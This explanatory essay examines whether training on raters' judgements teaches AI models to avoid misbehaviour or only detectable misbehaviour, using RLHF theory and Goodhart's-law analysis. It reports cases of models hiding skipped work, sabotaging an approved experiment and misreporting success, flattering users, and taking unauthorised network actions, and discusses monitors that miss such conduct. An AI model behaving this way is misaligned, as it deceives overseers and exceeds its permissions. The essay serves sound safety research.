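# Does Training AI to Avoid What Looks Bad Also Make It Avoid What Is Bad?

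## What a penalty on noticed misbehaviour can and cannot teach

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it and similar methods to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids conduct they do not want. Across these methods, the rater that judges the outputs may be a person, another model or an automatic test. Because a rater can penalise only the misbehaviour it notices, a model may learn to avoid what looks bad instead of what is bad. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much harm that difference does. Optimists hold that what looks bad usually is bad, while pessimists expect the remaining misbehaviour to be concentrated where nobody can check and where mistakes do the most harm.

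### From ratings to behaviour

Later developers followed the method OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. With the contractors' help, they assembled example answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked four to nine of the models' outputs at a time, for about 33,000 prompts.

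No team of 40 can read everything a model writes during a training run. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It turns a prompt and a response into a single number r, and the gap between two such numbers serves as a forecast of the rater's choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two answers get the same score, the reward model predicts that the rater is equally likely to pick either. If answer A scores 2 points higher, it predicts that the rater will pick A about 88% of the time. In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score also includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a language model optimised too strongly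 for the reward model's scores begins to exploit the reward model's errors.

The method does teach models to behave in ways that raters prefer. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the trained models made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. A rater can catch such inventions by rereading the prompt, but the contractors also did the counting, so neither figure includes inventions they missed. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the models to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Those contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

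Since then, software has often replaced the human rater. According to OpenAI's documentation, the grader in its reinforcement fine-tuning service for outside developers can be a separate model or a routine that measures how closely an output matches a reference text. The training loop is the same, and it still depends on what the grader detects.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that "reward" can mean. The first is the ground truth, a verdict more reliable than the raters' but impractical to use throughout training. The second is the rating that a person with limited time gives. The third is the proxy reward, an automatic score that replaces the person's rating in training and inherits the person's blind spots. For programming tasks, the team based the proxy on how people checked code. Their evaluators wrote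 an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Its scores correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49) and almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

### Two strategies that earn the same score

Training can favour one strategy over another only to the extent that the rater can tell their outputs apart. If doing the work and faking it give the rater the same evidence, both earn the same score on average, so training favours neither.

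Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a coding task given to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded. The author asked it to convert a program to asynchronous code (code that can work on one job while another waits) and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but left the program calling the old ones, built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model presented keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice for backward compatibility. When the author asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

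A rater might see three versions of that job. In one, the model does the whole conversion. In another, it skips the hard part and reports the gap. In the third, it skips the hard part and doesn't mention it. A rater who reads the summary and sees the tests pass will give the first and third the same mark, and may well mark the second down because its admission is the only visible flaw. Training with this rater cannot teach the model to do the hard part, but it can teach the model not to mention skipping it. Redwood Research's author tentatively guesses, from the outside, that something like this happened to Opus 4.5, with training on hard-to-grade work rewarding the model for skipping the parts where failure would show and for keeping quiet about it. The author concedes that poor ability and poor motives are hard to separate in many such cases.

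If the rater searches the code for calls to the old functions, the silent skip loses its advantage. Training then pushes the model towards the full conversion, which it may learn through either of two kinds of avoidance. *Looks-bad avoidance* is refraining from misbehaviour to the extent that raters would notice it. *Honest avoidance* is refraining because the misbehaviour is bad, whether or not anyone would notice. Both kinds of model finish the conversion for this rater, so a developer who watches only jobs of this sort cannot tell which kind the training has produced. They behave differently on a hard-to-check task, one where raters' judgement is unreliable and no automatic test decides whether the work is good. There the honest avoider still does the work or reports the gap, while the looks-bad avoider has no reason to do either.

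Neither definition requires a model to think about raters. A model that has only learned habits, such as finishing whatever a test covers and rushing the rest, still counts as a looks-bad avoider if those habits track what raters notice.

When fake and real success get the same score, the score alone does not favour the fake. The curator who recommended *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* to readers of the forum LessWrong argued that looking successful in some sense takes less effort than being successful, so a process that cannot separate the two ends up with models that try to look successful. This step is plausible, but it is weaker than the one before it. Where a developer penalises long answers or cuts off long runs, skipping work directly improves the score. Elsewhere the scores may stay equal, and the outcome then depends on what the model learned before, including any habits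 of thoroughness from tasks that somebody did check.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave the argument a mathematical form. In their model the AI system acts on the full state of affairs, s, while the rater sees only some observation of it, o(s), such as a log file. From the log the rater forms a belief B about what may have happened, and values the log at the average worth of the possibilities:

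G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over every course of events s′ that the rater considers possible

G is the true worth of a course of events, and G_obs is its apparent worth. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons, produces a system that maximises the average of G_obs. (The proof assumes that a given state always produces the same observation.)

In one worked example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log contains no line about the second package, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will score the blank log above an honest error message, so the agent learns to hide errors. In simulated training, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them when the rater's suspicion reached exactly the threshold predicted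 mathematically. The rater never sees the hidden failure on either side of that threshold, so greater distrust of blank logs can partly substitute for detecting it.

Raters who are too suspicious also cause problems. In a companion example, a successful installation prints nothing by default, and a rater who distrusts silence teaches the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. The general theorem covers both failures. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that RLHF favours does one of two things. It either makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the truly best policy, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less, which they call overjustification.

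Lang and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the learning algorithm exactly what raters can and cannot see. The corrected algorithm found the best policy in three of four variants of their examples, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The ordinary algorithm found it in none. In the error-hiding example, several different sets of rater preferences would have produced identical ratings, so no algorithm can identify the true set without further assumptions. The pessimists' case is incomplete because a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing by this stage, and the theorem does not settle whether that background makes the model more likely to adopt the honest interpretation of an ambiguous score.

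### When looks-bad avoidance is good enough

Take all the misbehaviour that a model would commit if nobody penalised it, and attach two numbers to each kind. Harm, h, is the damage it does if it goes through, whether or not anyone notices. Detectability, d, is the probability that the raters used in training notice it. Let E stand for the average over all cases. Assume, for simplicity, that training removes from each kind of misbehaviour exactly the share that raters catch. A fraction 1 − d of each kind then survives, and the residual harm is E[h(1 − d)]. Two lines of algebra take it apart:

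E[h(1 − d)] = E[h] − E[hd]

E[h(1 − d)] = E[h](1 − E[d]) − Cov(h, d)

The second line follows from the definition of covariance, Cov(h, d) = E[hd] − E[h]E[d]. The covariance is positive if raters notice the more harmful cases more often, and negative if they notice them less often.

An honest avoider refrains whether or not anyone would notice, so in this idealised picture its residual harm is zero. (Its innocent mistakes remain, but a looks-bad avoider makes those too.) Looks-bad avoidance is *benign* when its residual harm comes close to that, measured against the harm there was to begin with:

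E[h(1 − d)] / E[h] ≈ 0

How close is close enough depends on the use, and the formula cannot supply a cut-off.

The term E[h](1 − E[d]) is what would remain if harm and detectability had nothing to do with each other. In that case raters who catch 94% of misbehaviour would remove 94% of the harm. The dispute is about the correction. Dividing through by E[h] and rearranging gives

share of harm removed = E[d] + Cov(h, d) / E[h]

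so the sign of the covariance decides whether the raters' catch rate understates or overstates what training has achieved. Optimists expect a positive sign, since a deleted database draws more attention than a clumsy sentence. Pessimists expect a negative one, on the ground that the work with the highest stakes is often the work that raters are least able to judge. The sign alone does not make looks-bad avoidance benign, however. Raters who catch very little leave most of the harm in place even if what they catch is somewhat worse than average, and a slightly negative covariance does little damage when they catch nearly everything.

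The assumption that training removes exactly the misbehaviour raters catch can be wrong in either direction. Training may remove more if penalties for the lies raters notice make a model more truthful in general. It may also remove less, because the share of lies raters caught before training may not hold once a model has been optimised against those same raters.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the covariance can matter. Suppose ordinary misbehaviour makes up 99% of cases, with harm 1 and detectability 0.95, and rare misbehaviour makes up the other 1%, with harm 1,000. Average harm before training is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, and the rare cases account for 10 of that. The table compares raters who notice a tenth of the rare cases with raters who notice nearly all of them.

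| | Rare cases: d = 0.10 | Rare cases: d = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases caught | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| Cov(h, d) | −8.41 | +0.48 |
| Residual harm | 9.05 | 0.06 |
| Share of harm removed | about 18% | about 99.5% |

The catch rates of the two sets of raters differ by less than one percentage point. If a developer drew 300 cases at random, about three would be of the rare kind, too few to reveal the difference. Yet one set of raters leaves more than four fifths of the harm in place, while the other leaves about half a per cent.

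Each column relies on assumptions that favour its side. If the rare cases each do 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, raters who notice a tenth of them still remove about 52% of the total harm, and at 10 units they remove 87%. A pessimist therefore has to show both that raters miss most of the rare cases and that those cases account for most of the total harm. The optimist's assumed detectability of 0.999 is just as demanding. If detectability for the rare cases is 0.90, which would be a good score for most human inspectors, nearly a tenth of the original harm remains after training.

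## The case that what looks bad usually is bad

Four claims support the optimists' expectation that detectability rises with harm:

1. Raters look for certain signs because those signs have gone with harm in the past.
2. Harmful acts tend to leave traces, and more harmful acts leave more of them.
3. Hiding a fault takes extra skill and effort, so doing the work properly is often the easier way to look good.
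4. The misbehaviour that raters catch and the misbehaviour they miss may share a cause, such as carelessness, so that reducing one reduces the other.

The claims about signs and traces are about the world, so anyone could test them without training a model. The claim about a shared cause depends on which of the model's habits the training changes. The claim about hiding is about both the world and the model, because how hard it is to produce a convincing fake depends on the task and on the model's abilities.

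Several researchers hold views close to parts of this argument, including Jan Leike, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI. Neither makes the full argument. They argue mostly from measured improvements in models and much less from the nature of harm.

### The signs raters look for

A code reviewer distrusts a change that arrives without tests because untested changes have broken things before. Experience keeps such judgments roughly accurate, since colleagues tell a reviewer who keeps objecting to something harmless, and outages reveal dangerous changes that a reviewer approved. AI developers benefit from that experience when they hire raters, and ordinary users have some of it too. A thumbs-down from a ChatGPT user usually means something went wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*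 (2025).

But experience only corrects raters who learn how things turned out. Someone who scores an answer to a stranger's request for career advice never finds out whether the advice worked. Raters have also learned most of the signs they rely on from work done by people. A fluent, well-organised explanation is fair evidence that a person understands a subject, because people who don't understand it usually struggle to write one. A language model can write fluently about almost anything, so its fluency is weaker evidence of understanding. The claim is therefore strongest in fields such as programming, where people soon find out about mistakes in work they approved.

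### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

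Most of OpenAI's pre-launch checks were positive. The model did well on the standard test sets, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as the wrong call.

OpenAI finished releasing the model on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. By then complaints were widespread, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and included reports that the model supported outright delusions and destructive ideas.

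Optimists can take some comfort from this. The harmful fault was visible enough that a few days of public use exposed it. Even before the launch, the people who knew the model best had sensed something was wrong. If one user in a thousand recognises a fault and complains, the developer of a product with millions of users will hear about it almost at once.

The problem for optimists is that the public outcry came too late to shape the training, and the raters who did shape it included ChatGPT's users. Nothing was hidden from these users, and some of them liked the flattery they read. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A rater who sees only one flattering reply has little to object to, because a single reply looks harmless.

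There is also a selection effect. People know about this episode because anybody can recognise flattery in a screenshot. If a model had given slightly wrong tax advice to the same number of people, most of them would not have noticed anything to post about. The quick discovery is good evidence about faults that lay people can recognise, but little evidence about other faults.

### Traces, and who looks for them when

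The claim that more harm leaves more traces has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose a piece of misbehaviour leaves n traces. A rater looks in the right place with probability q, and on looking there spots each trace with probability p, independently of the others. Then

d = q · [1 − (1 − p)^n]

A fairly inattentive rater (p = 0.2) who always looks in the right place (q = 1) has a 20% chance of detecting a fault that leaves one trace, a 67% chance if it leaves five, and a 99% chance if it leaves twenty. If the number of traces rises with harm, this rater will miss many small faults and catch nearly all of the large ones, which is the pattern optimists need.

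Under the formula, however, detectability (d) can never exceed q. If the rater opens the relevant log only half the time, d stays below 50% even for an act that leaves a thousand traces there.

Plain evidence of bad behaviour can go unnoticed for months. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude never tried to conceal what it had done, yet Anthropic didn't find one of the incidents, which took place in January, until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it.

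The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This supports the optimists somewhat, because a thorough search of the records recovered the known cases. But the search covered only one kind of misbehaviour, and the reviewer was a model from the same family as the ones under review.

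A more harmful output doesn't always leave more traces. A misplaced decimal point in a table of drug doses can seriously harm patients, but it is a single character. When the traces do increase with the harm, they are often the harm itself, such as patients' symptoms, an outage or customers leaving, and they appear only after the rater has scored the output.

Detectability depends on who looks and when. Suppose a company asks a model for a memo on whether to enter a new market. A rater who reads it today can judge the prose, the structure and whether the figures add up, but can't tell whether the model analyzed the competitors carefully or wrote the first plausible thing. In six months the company may know how the competitors reacted and what customers were willing to pay. By then, a flaw's detectability might have risen from 0.1 to 0.6.

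A developer could take advantage of this by holding back part of the reward until the results are in. *Delayed checking* of this kind would bring some of the work that now counts as hard to check within the raters' reach. It has several drawbacks:

- A good memo can precede a bad outcome and a lazy memo a good one, so a developer would need many memos to separate quality from luck.
- If the company rejects the advice, nobody learns what following it would have done.
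- The verdict arrives late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, so a six-month delay would have delivered scores for one model just as its successor came out. The scores could still help to train the successor, or a reward model.
- Late detection does nothing about harm that has already happened, and it improves later models only if somebody feeds the verdict back into training.

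Delay therefore helps most when developers can sample the work in bulk, measure its results within months, and tolerate individual failures.

### When faking costs more than working

Doing a task properly is often the simplest way to pass a check. If the tests for a program are thorough, writing a program that works may well be easier than writing one that fails only in ways the tests miss. The LessWrong curator assumed the reverse, that looking successful takes less effort than being successful, and each assumption holds for some tasks.

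Let s be the probability that an honest attempt satisfies the rater, and a the probability that a fake does. Let w and f be what the effort of working and of faking costs in reward, for instance through a penalty on long runs. If a satisfied rater gives 1 point and a dissatisfied rater gives 0, honest work earns more on average when

s − w > a − f

To use invented numbers, s might be 0.95 and a 0.10 for a routine bug fix with good tests. Working then yields more net reward than faking unless the extra effort takes away more than 0.85 points, which is nearly the whole reward. For an open-ended research question, s might be 0.4, because honest research often fails, and a might be 0.5, because the rater cannot easily tell a real finding from a dressed-up one. Faking then yields more even if working takes no extra effort. A more capable model is likely to be better both at research and at dressing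 up a failure, so greater ability does not settle which option yields more.

The difficulty of faking good work also depends on the kind of fake. It takes skill to forge a benchmark result that holds up under inspection, but none to leave a problem out of a summary, as when Opus 4.5 skipped the hard part of the asynchronous-code job. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a case that combined a small amount of tampering with an omission. In a simulated AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that its team had approved. It put a file of zeros where the training job would load it instead of the approved data, and the job ran normally to the end without doing what the team intended. The model then reported a successful run and mentioned the zeros only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data.

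Many of the other models also interfered with the experiment without permission, but all except one of them told the team. Anthropic likewise found that Claude did not hide its actions in the four incidents. A reply to Redwood Research's essay on LessWrong also held that current models do not strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. The person who answered that reply agreed that models generally admit their mistakes when asked, but was less certain that they do not strategically cover them up.

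If models generally admit faults when asked, a rater can make faults much easier to detect just by asking. This is probably the easiest improvement available to the optimists. It would not last if raters marked a model down for each admission, because that would teach the model to stop admitting faults. Current models may also admit faults because they learned to from examples of honest conduct, rather than because hiding them is too hard. In that case, getting better at hiding need not change their behaviour.

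### Whether caught and missed misbehaviour share a cause

A model that rereads its work before submitting it will find errors both in the parts the rater checks and in the parts the rater ignores. If training against visible errors teaches the model to reread, it also removes errors that no rater would have caught, and residual harm falls below E[h(1 − d)], the level in the idealised picture.

If g is the share of missed misbehaviour that disappears in this way, and the effect is the same for every kind of misbehaviour, the residual harm is (1 − g) · E[h(1 − d)]. In the earlier example, where raters noticed only a tenth of the rare and very harmful cases, about 82% of the original harm remained after training. With g = 0.5, about 41% remains. To bring the figure below 5%, g would have to be about 0.94. A shared cause can therefore help a great deal, but where raters miss most of the harm,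 it has to account for nearly all of the missed misbehaviour before training AI to avoid what looks bad leaves little harm.

Training could teach the model to reread all of its work or only the parts that raters check. Rereading only those parts earns the same ratings for less work, but rereading everything is a simpler habit because the model doesn't have to learn what raters check.

In *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made an early argument that training works against hidden faults. They argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, would make an AI less likely to secretly plan to kill its developers, because it could take apart the circuitry behind such a plan and rebuild it into something that improves performance. On this view, developers have far more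 control over an AI's motives than parents have over a child's. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes and criticises the essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Byrnes replied that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, so the argument must fail for at least some kinds of learning. He expects powerful AI to learn more like a brain than like a language model. For systems trained much like current language models, he found many of the optimistic claims plausible, but also the pessimistic ones, and he left that debate to others.

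Even for language models, the argument covers fewer cases than the optimists need. It applies to hidden mechanisms that take up capacity without improving the score, which might include a secret murder plot. It doesn't apply to a habit of skimping on whatever nobody checks, because that habit saves effort without lowering the score, so gradient descent creates no pressure to remove it.

Anthropic's work after the four incidents provides more direct evidence. One fault it identified was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing its task. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training environments to its reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test, one not used in training. The improvement spread beyond the training cases, as we would expect if the training and test cases shared a cause. This suggests that g is above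 zero. But Anthropic already knew what biased reasoning looked like and could write a test for it, so the result doesn't show how large g is for faults that nobody has thought to test.

To one Redwood Research author, current models often seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual work and writing. He expects this to have partly separate causes from their tendency to make poor work look successful. If he is right, training against one problem may not fully fix the other. For example, a developer could train a model not to oversell its code and find that its essays were still perfunctory.

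### Better audits, on "easy mode"

Leike's evidence for optimism comes from automated audits. An auditor model receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people. The auditor tries to draw bad behaviour out of the tested model, and a third model judges the transcript. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike calls these audits the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one.

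By this measure, models improved over six months of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, was much better aligned than the Claude models of May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. Leike had been worried earlier in the year, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people in evaluations. He changed his mind because simple remedies worked so well. To reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions of its own accord while working as an agent, his colleagues made some example data, training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. He writes that agentic misalignment "went to essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

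Leike concluded that only a small part of the improvement came from models recognising that they were being tested. His team found a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being evaluated and removed it. The final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. He did not claim to know whether the same was true of other companies' models.

Later work found failures that the "essentially 0" figure did not capture. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But when they searched for new failures in the summer of 2026, they found models from several companies secretly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information. Because they were looking specifically for failures, their results cannot show whether misbehaviour as a whole had become more or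 less common, but they do show that good results on one set of scenarios did not rule out serious failures in others.

The audits also missed what happened in the cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic says its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment that severe. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised a similar concern in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and had the impression that similar behaviours might remain undetected.

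Leike acknowledges limits to his case. He writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they cannot, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress, for reasons it does not fully understand. He hopes developers will never have to face that problem unaided. They would only need to build a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research, and whose work they can still follow, then have it work on the harder systems.

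Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail at it many times, learn from the failures and still be all right. The GPT-4o episode fits that description well. But his argument assumes that people will notice the failures and can survive them, which is much of what the optimists set out to show. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, partly because current models turned out better aligned than he had expected.

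Barak's position is more guarded. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he writes that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with their developers' written specifications. But he thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the last one, but people give it work where each failure does three times the damage, expected harm still rises by half. He also rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research, which he expects to need many rounds of experiment.

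He is most encouraged that alignment has kept improving even though, as he sees it, models have outgrown reliable human supervision. He connects this with the absence of very significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models. If that continues, developers may be able to detect bad behavior that a person would miss. He warns that scheming models would make alignment hard even to measure.

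However, a monitor can fail without collusion. In the worst of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested several kinds of monitor on the record of this incident. A new live monitor that can block actions reliably caught the behaviour. Another, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed it because the reasoning led it to conclude that the actions had no real consequences.

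## Why a correlation measured before training may not survive it

Average detectability and its covariance with harm describe a particular collection of outputs. To estimate them, a developer has to sample outputs from a model, ask raters to judge those outputs, and compare the ratings with a more reliable verdict. Training against those raters changes what the model writes. If training makes convincing failures more common, the earlier estimates no longer describe the model that people use.

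In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version of what people now call Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is unclear from either version how much pressure a measure can take, or whether the outcome is merely useless or harmful.

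El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, made the question precise by splitting the measure into two parts:

M = G + ξ

When raters score outputs, M is the score an output gets, G is how good the output is, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is how much better it looks than it is. An output with misbehaviour that raters miss has a large ξ, because they score it as if nothing were wrong.

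### Two scores with nearly the same correlation

Suppose a model writes a batch of outputs and the developer keeps the one that looks best. This is a simple stand-in for training, which also moves a model towards outputs that score well. The numbers below are invented.

In the *bell-curve case*, quality (G) and the raters' error (ξ) are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.75. The correlation between looks and quality is then 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8. The best-looking of 1,000 outputs scores about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on looks, so its quality is on average 0.8 × 3.24 ≈ 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting directly on quality would give 3.24, so the only effect of the raters' errors is to reduce the gain by a fifth.

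The *rare-fake case* is the same except that one output in 1,000 looks 10 standard deviations better than average but is only average. These fakes raise the variance in how good outputs look from 1 to about 1.10, so the correlation drops only to roughly 0.8/√1.10 ≈ 0.76. But a batch of 1,000 has a 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63% chance of containing at least one fake. When it does, the developer picks a fake, because a genuine output almost never looks that good.

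| Outputs to choose from | Quality of the pick, bell-curve case | Quality of the pick, rare-fake case | Chance that the pick is a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 | over 99.9% |

(Quality is the expected number of standard deviations above the average output.)

A developer who chooses among ten outputs would hardly notice the fakes. With more outputs to choose from, quality in the rare-fake case peaks somewhere between 100 and 200 outputs and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern across a wide range of simulated environments, where, with high probability, optimising an imperfect reward first improves performance on the true objective and later worsens it.

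Measuring the correlation before training would probably not reveal the problem. If the developer carefully checks 300 random outputs, there is a 74% chance that none of them is a fake, and the sample then looks just like the bell-curve case. The two cases differ in the tail of ξ, meaning how often an output looks far better than it is.

The fakes in this example are of average quality, so even extreme selection for looks does no worse than picking at random. If the fakes were one standard deviation worse than average, picking the best-looking of 10,000 outputs would be clearly worse than picking at random. Training can go further than selection because it makes a rewarded output more likely next time, so even occasional fakes can be reinforced. A run that samples 100,000 outputs would produce about 100 fakes and reinforce them all, unless something prevented it.

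### Weak, strong and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied what happens when a developer keeps a smaller and smaller fraction of the top-scoring outputs. Except in one theorem, they assumed that the difference between score and quality is independent of quality. They called Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation between score and quality in the top fraction falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and *strong* if it turns negative, so that further selection does harm. Whether either happens depends on the tails of the distributions of quality and of the difference between score and quality.

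With normal distributions, the correlation within the top fraction goes to zero extremely slowly as that fraction gets smaller. In the normal example, it is still about 0.33 among the top thousandth, where quality averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Quality can therefore improve steadily even as the correlation shrinks.

When quality has an upper limit and ξ follows an exponential distribution, the effect is weak: quality improves up to a point and then stays level. If ξ instead follows a power law, very large errors are much less rare and the effect is strong: quality rises and then drops back to the level of an unselected output. This happens because, under a power law, the larger the value an error is known to exceed, the more it exceeds that value by on average. A poor output needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, so on average it passes by more. The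 highest scores among the outputs that pass therefore tend to belong to the poorer ones.

Quality may also have a long tail, with a few outputs vastly better than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that when the tails of quality and rating error both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring outputs approaches 1. An extreme score then usually reflects extreme quality, and the raters become more reliable as selection gets stricter. This theorem could support optimism about tasks where great work is far better than good work and is hard to fake.

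The most worrying theorem drops the assumption that raters' errors are independent of output quality. Its raters are right on average at every level of quality, and their errors have the same variance throughout, but the errors have heavier tails for worse outputs. As selection gets stricter, the expected quality of the selected outputs eventually falls without limit. This formalizes the pessimists' fear that the worst outputs are the ones that occasionally look wonderful. However, the theorem only proves that such a case can exist, and its distributions were chosen to produce the result.

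For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the correlation before selection. By this rule, a developer should keep roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9, and would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely. The rule is overcautious when tails are thin. In the bell-curve case, selecting even the top 0.1% is a good choice at a correlation of 0.8.

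Their simulation also had a correlation of 0.8. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the measure underestimates the drift. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the best one achieved a true satisfaction score of 56,539, while the one the measure ranked highest achieved 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about what happens in practice. But it does show that a feedback loop between the algorithm and the user can produce a heavy tail without anyone writing one into the model.

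In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption in two worked cases, added a benign category, and redefined "strong" and "weak".

| Effect | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| None | No separate definition | Correlation stays positive and quality approaches its maximum |
| Benign | No separate definition | Correlation goes to zero but quality still approaches its maximum |
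| Weak | Correlation goes to about zero | Quality stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Correlation becomes negative | Quality falls to its minimum |

The power-law case in which quality drops back to average is therefore strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one. The new categories also overlap. With normal distributions, the correlation shrinks towards zero but stays above it at every cut-off, so the case meets the definitions of both "none" and "benign". *Benign* here means only that selection keeps helping. It doesn't imply that the remaining harm is close to an honest avoider's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the word differently, for cases where quality has a heavier tail than the discrepancy.

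In Majka and El-Mhamdi's first worked case, quality G and the score's error ξ are jointly normal. Selecting for high scores then raises quality even if G and ξ depend on each other, provided that G varies more than ξ. The condition can be simplified, because the expected quality of the top-scoring outputs is proportional to Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ), which is also the covariance between score and quality. So under joint normality, any positive correlation between score and quality measured before selection is enough for selection to keep raising quality.

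In the other case, quality follows an exponential distribution, ξ has a heavy tail, and large errors tend to go with poor outputs. Quality falls to its minimum as selection gets stricter, and it falls faster when the tail of ξ is lighter, the opposite of what the independent cases would lead one to expect. A developer who knew the shape of the raters' error distribution, but not which outputs had the large errors, could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how selection affects quality.

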